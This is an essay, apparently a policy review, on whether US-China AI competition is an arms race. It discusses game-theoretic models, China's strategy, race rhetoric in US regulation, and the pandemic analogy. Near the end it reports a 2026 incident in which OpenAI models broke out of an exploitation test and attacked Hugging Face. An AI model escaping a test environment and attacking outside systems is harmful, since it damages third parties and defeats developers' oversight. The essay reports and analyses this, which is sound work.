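Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government knows the danger of building superintelligence but goes ahead because it fears a rival. The United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Given the 10% risk of losing control, it would hold back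 only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too, which is far more trust than the 50% in the table.

### How the description could come true

In the stag hunt, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is 60% likely to be careful. Being careful then has an expected payoff of 2.8 and racing 2.6, so Washington is careful. After a year of speeches about a Chinese sprint for dominance, Washington's estimate falls to 40%. Being careful now has an expected payoff of 2.2 and racing 2.4, so Washington races. Beijing sees this, lowers its own estimate that Washington will be careful, and races too. China may not have been racing when officials gave the speeches, but it is now, and each country gets 2 instead of 4.

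This is only a model, and nobody has measured such a fall in officials' beliefs. Experiments on crime metaphors suggest that 20 points would be a large effect for a phrase, although near the threshold a fall from 51% to 49% would be enough. The argument also assumes that the countries are in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would race whatever anyone said, so critics who blame the race on the way people talk about it are assuming, usually without saying so, that mutual care was a real possibility.

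Many critics argue that describing AI competition as an arms race can intensify the rivalry. Heather Roff, then a researcher at Cambridge, warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that military framing could lead to policies that escalate rivalry and make conflict more likely. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. They describe a self-reinforcing security dilemma in which each country's investment gives the other more evidence that the competition is urgent.

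The same concern runs through *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from a Cambridge project led by Verity Harding, formerly head of policy at Google DeepMind. Harding expects countries to compete over AI in any case. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she worries that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race "will react accordingly", and that their only rule will be not to slow down and not to help anyone else speed up. Another contributor, the historian of war Lawrence Freedman, shows that domestic pressure can keep countries in such competitions as much as any real strategic need. In Wallace's terms, competitions sustained by domestic pressure would not be arms races.

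In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States actually had more. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) uses this "missile gap" as an example of a country racing because it misjudged its rival. It recommends that countries collect better intelligence on their rivals and assess it soberly, not that they stop worrying about them.

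The same recommendation follows from the model. A country that is careful while its rival races gets 1, the worst result in either game, so falsely reassuring a country is as dangerous as falsely alarming it. Katzke and Futerman suggest inspections, which let each country see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. Drawing on research on arms control, they note that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. They think superintelligence projects would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI. This seems optimistic, because the companies that might build superintelligence also sell ordinary AI and can use the same data centres for both.

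### Who is competing, and for what

The evidence on military spending points against an arms race. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1%. He preferred to call the rivalry an "adoption competition", because the advantage goes to the armed forces that learn to use the technology well, not necessarily those that get it first.

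Wallace's test measures total military spending, so it can miss a new technology that matters a great deal but is still a tiny part of that total. It also leaves out private investment, which accounts for most of the money going into AI, even though armies can buy what companies develop. Scharre replies that including private investment would raise the totals but make "arms race" a less accurate description, because companies put little of that money into weapons.

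Companies are competing hard. Lewis regards the contest as mainly commercial, with revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who says the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, is between companies that are mostly American. The economist Diane Coyle suggested in her essay for the Cambridge collection, *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), that people have projected this struggle for market share onto countries. Companies take customers from one another, but a country can gain from a technology developed elsewhere, as most countries did from electricity.

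The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. This account fits the facts better than that of a single race. The distinction matters for policy because a government can by law slow a race between companies in its own territory, but has no such power over another state.

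The most systematic study of how governments themselves see the competition covers 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, a German summary of research they published with Daniel Lambach in 2025, found four ways in which these papers depart from an arms race:

- Governments alternate between treating AI as a contest that one side must lose and as something from which everyone can gain.
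- They present themselves as the organisers of networks of companies, universities and ministries, not as single actors.
- They want prosperity and prestige as well as security.
- They mostly describe AI as a key technology for the whole economy, and only occasionally as a weapon.

Schmid and colleagues build on an objection from Asaro's *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019). As they present it, the term "arms race" makes states look as if they care only about security in a world of pure competition. They instead propose "geopolitical innovation race" for a competition over technological supremacy between rivals who also cooperate. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a note from their research group, PEASEC, adds that governments rarely take existing opportunities to cooperate.

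The findings have two limits. Governments publish their strategy papers, so they have good reason to sound peaceful and prosperous in them. The papers cited in the German summary also date from 2017 to 2021, before chatbots made AI a central political issue, and Schmid and colleagues note that the American state and industry have grown closer since 2025. Their new name is more accurate but doesn't solve the problem they started with, because it keeps the race metaphor, which they themselves say helps turn innovation into a matter of geopolitics.

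Describing AI competition as a race between two superpowers also casts most other countries as spectators. Coyle thinks this harms countries such as Britain, because it makes their AI policy look like a choice of sides. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), where Harding's project is based, researchers read 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union and NATO. They expected the bodies to split into rival camps, but found many shared priorities. In the Cambridge collection, Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, uses Japan's experience to warn that countries outside the two superpowers can lose influence by being complacent about new technology.

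### What China is trying to do

Whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race depends heavily on what the Chinese government wants. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this and largely agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that the US government has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

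Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion is about who describes AI competition as a race, and that description could be accurate even if only one side uses it. Rendall and colleagues state that they describe only China's public behaviour, and a secret programme might leave much the same public record as no programme at all.

Chinese policy documents partly support those who doubt that AI competition is an arms race. The fullest account is American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. The essay favours strong American competition with China, so there is no obvious reason to suspect it of playing down the threat. In August 2025, a month after the White House published its plan for winning the race, China's State Council issued a plan called AI Plus, which mentions neither competition nor America. It covers the use of AI in science, industry and government, and aims for 70% integration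 of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets with models invented elsewhere.

This rests on a view of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. American Affairs attributes the comparison to a school of thought, not to the plan itself. The best-known statement of this view is *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee, who argued that after a breakthrough the advantage passes from a few elite researchers to the many engineers who apply it. Lee thought AGI was decades or centuries away. On this view there is nothing to reach first, because two countries can both have the technology, as they can both have electricity, and the one that uses it better gains more.

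American Affairs describes this as perhaps the most influential Chinese view in practice, but warns against assuming that the government shares it. It says there are new reasons to think that party officials take superintelligence seriously. Some Chinese companies certainly do; the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu, which develop large models, have said that their mission is to achieve AGI by scaling those models up. Other Chinese researchers expect to reach AGI through robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. The essay concludes that the central government hasn't settled on one approach and is supporting several.

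Official language has also become more ambitious. A Chinese national plan from 2017 already referred to a "first-mover advantage" in AI. The five-year plan approved in March 2026 mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous one, and calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications". This is China's own military metaphor, but it refers to the use of AI in industry, not AGI.

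Investment might be a better guide to China's aims than documents, but it is hard to interpret. American Affairs reports that the Bank of China announced plans in January 2025 for 1 trillion yuan of funding across the whole AI industry, which could pay for a race or for wider use. Local rewards are more revealing. Hangzhou pays 1 million yuan to a company that makes its model open source, and five times as much for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry, which favours adoption over building the most powerful model. But China might spend this way even if it wanted to race, because the United States restricts its access to advanced chips.

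Chinese developers have long published their model weights for anyone to download, which would be unusual in an arms race. Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS has since reported that Beijing announced draft export controls, which could signal a move away from this openness. If the government adopts them, one of the differences that Rendall and colleagues found between AI and the nuclear arms race will shrink. It would still be unclear whether China was joining a race or responding to years of American limits on chips. In Richardson's model, a response to those limits would appear as a larger b.

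On this evidence, China wants to lead in AI and is spending heavily to do so, but the claim that its government is rushing to build superintelligence remains unproven. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to start doing so if it comes to believe the American account of the race.

### Real rivalry and the value of a lead

Critics of the phrase "arms race" don't deny that armies are competing over AI. Scharre describes a security dilemma over speed. If one side lets machines take decisions that people used to take, its forces react faster, and the other side may have to follow even if it distrusts the machines. Something similar has already happened in financial markets, where automated trading in thousandths of a second contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded by halting trade automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator can halt a war. Scharre is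 willing to call this military competition an arms race in speed, as biologists use the phrase for predators and prey that evolve against each other.

Rushing is dangerous even without an arms race. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The Osprey was not part of an arms race, so the case suggests that ordinary deadlines are enough to make armed forces cut tests. Belief in a race could only add to the pressure.

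*The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races* (2025) proposes that AI is speeding up several overlapping arms races in nuclear, cyber and air warfare. This seems a fair compromise, since it keeps the term for actual arms and leaves out chatbots. However, the boundary between arms and other AI may become harder to draw as more AI has both civilian and military uses. Chatham House (2026) reports that this growth is among the pressures leading more countries to develop their own AI.

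A lead can also matter without any weapons, as Scharre shows with the industrial revolution. In 1790 Europe had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, likewise expect AI to add greatly to a state's power, and say this is why the United States, China and others are investing so much. Someone who has this history in mind can reasonably fear falling behind, whether or not the contest is an arms race. But Europe built its lead over more than a century by using machines across whole economies, which is closer to China's AI+ plan than to a sprint.

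Arbel and Tokson answer that leads in AI don't last because knowledge spreads. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to reason at length before answering, it kept the method secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Competitors can also train their models on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has documented campaigns by three Chinese developers to do this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A country that speeds up its own AI development may therefore speed up its rival's too.

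Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, notably in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that cannot be downloaded. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI is different, but that is truer of its algorithms than of the chips it runs on.

Their argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, so that a rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues, writing five months later, think the early stages of this process are arguably already visible in the work that AI agents do for AI developers. If AI speeds up its own development enough, a lead of a few months could widen before the knowledge leaked, and there would then be something to win.

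### What would count as winning

Speakers who move between "race", "arms race", "space race" and "war" are also changing what victory means.

| Word | What counts as winning | How it ends | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Reaching the finish line first | Somebody crosses the line | Speed |
| Arms race | Being stronger than the rival, or at least not weaker | The rivals agree to stop, run out of money or fight | Matching whatever the rival builds, or negotiating limits |
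| Space race | Being first to achieve a famous feat | The public accepts the feat as decisive | Heavy spending on one chosen goal |
| War | Making the enemy give in | Surrender or a settlement | Weakening the enemy as well as strengthening oneself |

A plain race is the least suitable of the four unless someone can say where the finish line is. *Against racing to AGI* points out that "there is no GDP race", because countries try to grow richer with no end point. It suggests that AI powerful enough to give one state a decisive advantage over all others could be a finish line. Harding replies that AI has no such line, as do Arbel and Tokson. They are right about nearly everything AI does today, but they and the advocates of racing disagree about whether superintelligence would be one. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that governments and companies are competing for supremacy without a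 clear idea of what winning would mean.

Both sides cite the space race. The White House plan uses it as proof that America wins races. Arbel and Tokson say it doesn't fit AI because it had a real ending, with a flag on the Moon. But the Moon became the finish line only because President Kennedy chose it, after the Soviet Union had put up the first satellite and the first man in space. Politicians could also declare a finish line for AI, such as the first system to pass some test of general intelligence, and the winner would get prestige whether or not it got any lasting power. Harding recommends the space race because diplomacy turned a dangerous rivalry into common rules. The United States and the Soviet Union were still competing in 1967, two years before the Moon landing, when they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit.

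In an arms race, a lead lasts only until the rival catches up. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the only lasting way to win an AI arms race would be to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it so severely that it submitted for good, which would turn the race into a war. Few of the people who promise to win the AI race propose any of this. Most of their proposals, such as more power stations and fewer rules for AI companies, would leave China free to keep competing.

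## How the race with China is used in arguments over regulation

Some Americans cite the race with China to argue for fewer rules for AI companies. Others have cited it to argue for stopping chip sales to China, for allowing those sales, or for international limits on AI. Critics often treat three separate claims as one: that many people use the race story, that it benefits those who use it, and that it has changed policy. Examples from speeches could prove the first claim without showing that the story changed any law.

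The fullest history of the argument is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026. Its writer drew on *When the Chips are Down*, an academic paper co-written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. The writer and co-authors have a stake in the subject. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the strongest version of the race story a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks that also funds the journalism centre where the writer works. A publication with that backing might be expected to favour AI safety rules, but the article also criticises its funder's allies, naming the think tanks RAND and CSET, both funded by Open Philanthropy, among the groups that appear to have shaped Washington's thinking about the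 race.

### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles took notice at once. The same year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch".

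In 2021, a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the reasoning behind chip controls narrowed. Officials first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, and then about China in particular, an authoritarian state that might reach AGI first. After ChatGPT, many people in Washington also came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance. These beliefs gave them a reason to slow China down, and restricting its access to chips was the obvious way to do it.

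In his farewell address, Biden insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI, but he did not conclude that American developers needed fewer rules. He warned in the same speech of new threats without safeguards, which his 2023 executive order on AI had included. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the speech as evidence that both parties accept the race with China.

### Selling chips to win the same race

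Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, soon cited the model to defend the revocation. Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung" American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same, which he said it obviously wouldn't. But China's binding rules for generative AI had been in force since 2023.

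The new administration also changed what it means to win the race. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If AGI is not imminent, there is less reason to keep chips from China and more reason to sell them. Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less incentive to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, said America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

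Others supported this change for different reasons. The free-market R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly communicated export controls have led other countries to favour local suppliers over American ones, which gives China an opening. Phenomenal World (2025), which is much more critical of American business, attributes the change to technology executives who had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking abroad for profit.

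The two administrations were therefore trying to win different contests. Biden's officials wanted to reach a powerful technology before China, while Trump's advisers wanted the largest share of a world market. But the division isn't complete, because in November 2026 Trump's government moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). A government can defend both allowing some chip sales to China and blocking other routes to the same kind of hardware as ways to win.

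### Using China against rules at home

Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate in April 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users. He described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat" and argued that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean that "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". According to Abiri, Zuckerberg's prepared notes also included a description of American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook's problems with personal data did not depend on Chinese competition.

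In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them.

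OpenAI made the fullest use of the argument in its March 2025 submission on the White House AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, the submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI also wrote that state AI laws could "undermine" national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. The connection to competition with China is fairly clear for data centres and less clear for copyright, though OpenAI could reply that Chinese developers train on the same books without paying.

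In its submission, Google also described a global competition and asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic supported American "dominance" and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful models quickly. Companies that accept the race framing therefore don't always argue for less oversight.

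Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the race. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Nearly all of Cruz's colleagues also wanted to beat China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

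Abiri finds a weaker version of the same argument in Beijing. In 2018, Xi Jinping urged China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. The government's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required a licence before any release. The final version dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer the reasons for the change from public statements, because the party doesn't publish its deliberations.

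### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign an order that would have let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. About three hours before the ceremony, the White House called off the signing, Lawfare reports. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

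The reports that Trump cited the race are therefore correct, but it is less certain that the race was his real reason. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that several chief executives couldn't attend the signing. Sacks, who had by then left the White House, had phoned Trump to object. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who both run companies that develop advanced models, had done the same, according to *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Fortune, 2026). PYMNTS reports that Musk publicly denied pressing for the order to be shelved. Two other developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system.

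Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days later. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports one notable change, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing. If concern about China caused the postponement, its lasting effect was to give agencies 60 fewer days to examine a model. That matters to an agency testing models for dangerous abilities, but it is a much smaller change than the headlines in May suggested.

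### Use, benefit and influence

Republicans and Democrats, chip sellers and chip buyers, and two very different administrations have all used the race story in public documents. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature on one version of the story and traces that version largely to the habit of treating AI as a security matter. These examples don't show how often lobbyists mention China compared with jobs, cost or free speech. Measuring that would require counting the arguments in a fair sample of hearings and submissions.

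There is also good evidence that people who describe a race with China would gain from the policies they recommend. Nvidia would sell more chips. Scale AI, whose founder has warned Congress about Chinese AI spending, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to beat China. He then started an investment fund that buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion.

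The speakers may be sincere, and Transformer accepts that some are true believers. Someone who expects AGI soon has good reason to both warn about it and invest in chips. The disagreement between companies is more revealing, because each supports the policy that suits its business. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, says that sales will win the race, while Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors need those chips, says that export controls will.

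Evidence that the story changed policy is much weaker, and the best of it concerns chip controls. Axios reported in January 2025 that senior Biden officials had privately described every move as calculated to keep China from getting ahead in AI. *Wired* traced the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission. But the government publicly justified the controls by citing military use of the chips, and a president could have restricted them for that reason without believing in a race to AGI.

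The race argument has worked less well in domestic regulation. The ban on state laws failed in the Senate, the governor who vetoed SB 1047 gave another reason, and Trump soon signed the order he had postponed. The Senate vote is a clear counterexample to what Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described as an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In Brookings' discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Edelman said that competition with China doesn't drive most American policy, though some people on both sides see everything as a race.

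The story of a race with China could still have influenced decisions that left no record. A senator who expects to be accused of helping China may never introduce a bill, and voting records would not show it. This is plausible, but researchers would need interviews or private papers to test it.

### Three premises behind deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether the argument is sound. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and deal with the risks later. Abiri says the argument holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down substantially, and getting ahead improves security on balance.

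Abiri cites Stanford's *AI Index* as evidence against a lasting American lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. More recently, *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, described openly published models as consistently catching up with the leaders within months.

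Such gaps can make rivals look closer than they are. When two models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores no longer show which is better. A stronger argument for speed than test scores is that data centres, chips and established customers are harder to copy than models. Microsoft, for example, can put AI into office software that already has more than 400 million paid users. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) supports both sides. It finds that chip controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and that Chinese developers responded with models that need less computing. Abiri's evidence, like Arbel and Tokson's, is convincing about models but much less so about hardware, and it leaves open what would happen if AI sped up its own development.

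Abiri collects cases from other industries on whether rules slow developers down. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Companies that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992.

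These cases show that regulators can work quickly, but they are weak evidence that rules cost little. Companies that pass a regulator's tests were probably already better than their peers, and investors may have noticed. Drug companies pay fees that helped speed up reviews, which come after years of clinical trials. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive. One study he cites found that American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

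The best reply to Abiri's argument that a lead lasts only a few months uses one of his own examples. To show that American companies aren't the only ones with rules, he mentions China's security assessments, and he reports that the assessments delayed a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu by about six months. If he is right about leads, a delay that long could use up all of one, which makes slow rules a more serious problem. He can answer that similar rules in both countries would delay both, and that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks. A review with a fixed time limit, such as the 30 days in Trump's order, would also delay a developer far less than an open-ended one.

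The last premise is that speed brings security. Its supporters can cite the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued in 1968 that a large imbalance of power favours peace, because the stronger side needn't fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. JD Vance, the US vice president, warned at the Paris AI summit in 2025 that authoritarian states were using AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services. Abiri replies that releasing AI without safeguards soon gives everyone the same abilities, first for propaganda and hacking, then for biological weapons, and eventually leads to systems that nobody controls.

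Organski's argument depends on a large and lasting imbalance, so it fails if the Chinese are only a few months behind. A short lead could still help with defence. If American developers are first to build a model that finds security flaws in software, they can fix the flaws before other countries have a similar model. The June order does something like this by setting up a centre to find and repair such flaws. But under the order, the government also asks developers to let it examine their models before release, and Trump had worried that this kind of oversight would make America lose its lead.

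Abiri makes a strong case against giving up all oversight for speed, but few politicians argue for that so bluntly. Cruz's complaint about "European-style regulations" is more modest. A senator could vote against a particular licensing law because it would cost too much and protect too few people, without believing that America's lead will last. That objection is compatible with Abiri's conclusion that *how* governments regulate matters more than whether they do.

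### Race language in favour of restraint

People who want limits on AI also talk about a race, usually to say that both sides could lose. Rendall and colleagues write of an "ASI race" (for artificial superintelligence) that governments should avert. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues for holding back on the basis of American interests alone. Like *The Manhattan Trap*, it warns that a frightened rival might attack first, and it adds that a war with a country of similar strength would severely harm even the winner.

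On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Musk publicly agreed, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) includes Google among the companies whose leaders supported a coordinated slowdown. Some of these leaders had spent years warning about Chinese competition. Trump's allies suggested that the leaders' concerns about safety were self-serving, as critics of the race story had said of the earlier warnings about China.

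Trump answered the next day that America was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On 24 September, before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

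Trump took a different tone in a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, shortly after the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, but he opposed any rules that would leave America in "a deep second position" and claimed China had nothing comparable. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that the level of safeguards he would accept remains unclear. Within two weeks he had warned other leaders against robust regulation and, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026), said that he and Xi wanted to cooperate on safety.

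In that interview, Trump treated the race as a limit on how strict the rules could be, not as a reason to have none. By that reasoning, the stricter China's own rules are, the less an American rule would put the United States behind. Xiao Qian, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University, responded in 环球时报's *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026) that China already has a fairly complete system of AI regulation, including specific rules for humanlike AI and for agents. The newspaper, known in English as the *Global Times*, is state-run, and Xiao had an obvious reason to praise Chinese policy. But Abiri's account of the 2023 rules also contradicts Trump's claim that China has no such restrictions.

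American race language can also make restraint harder to defend in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening words, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes how hawks in each country can help hawks in the other.

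On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which would endanger every country, no matter which was ahead. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Both the United States and China belong to the G20. If both accepted the same checks, Trump's condition about not falling far behind would be much easier to meet, but if only the United States accepted them, American opponents of the checks could repeat Zuckerberg's 2018 argument.

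## Comparing AI to a pandemic

If AI endangers every country, regardless of which one leads in developing it, then it is more like a disease than an enemy. No country benefits from a pandemic, so the comparison gives governments a reason to share what they know instead of hiding it from rivals. But people use the comparison to make several different claims about AI, and the laws it suggests depend on whether they have in mind a natural virus or one from a laboratory.

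| In a pandemic | In AI | Policy the match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | A model, or its harmful output | Early warning, by testing models for dangerous abilities |
| Transmission | Copying of software or of false content | Containment, such as isolating systems during tests |
| Outbreak | An incident, such as an AI system breaking into a company | Compulsory incident reports, and notice to other countries |
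| Immunity | Resilience | Stockpiled defences, such as backups and software fixes |
| Public health agency | AI regulator | A permanent staff that investigates incidents and coordinates the response |

Some of these policies already have detailed models in public health. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

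A similar rule for AI would have to deal with incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. A 24-hour rule might have shortened that gap, but only if OpenAI already knew that its models had escaped.

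### A ranking, an infection and a worm

The 2023 statement on extinction risk likened AI to pandemics only in the priority it should receive. A RAND (2024) assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security similarly covered AI alongside severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. Michael Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, names AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change as dangers that need planet-wide remedies. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still cited the 2023 statement, arguing that so many leading experts, many independent of the industry, deserve to be taken seriously.

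The evidence for ranking AI with pandemics is uneven. Influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and COVID-19 killed millions, whereas the case for an AI catastrophe of that size rests on argument and expert judgment. But the ranking could be right even if AI is nothing like a disease. RAND's list also includes supervolcanoes, which work nothing like AI.

AI may also increase the risk of literal pandemics. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Tabarrok (2026) argues in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* that AI therefore makes preparing for pandemics more valuable. Honigsbaum (2026) reports several scientists' doubts in *Regulate or die!*. The virologist Kristian Andersen called many of the examples basic research with "scary-sounding names", and Drew Endy,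 a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considered AI's present effect on biological risk modest. Settling this dispute about real viruses wouldn't show whether AI itself resembles one.

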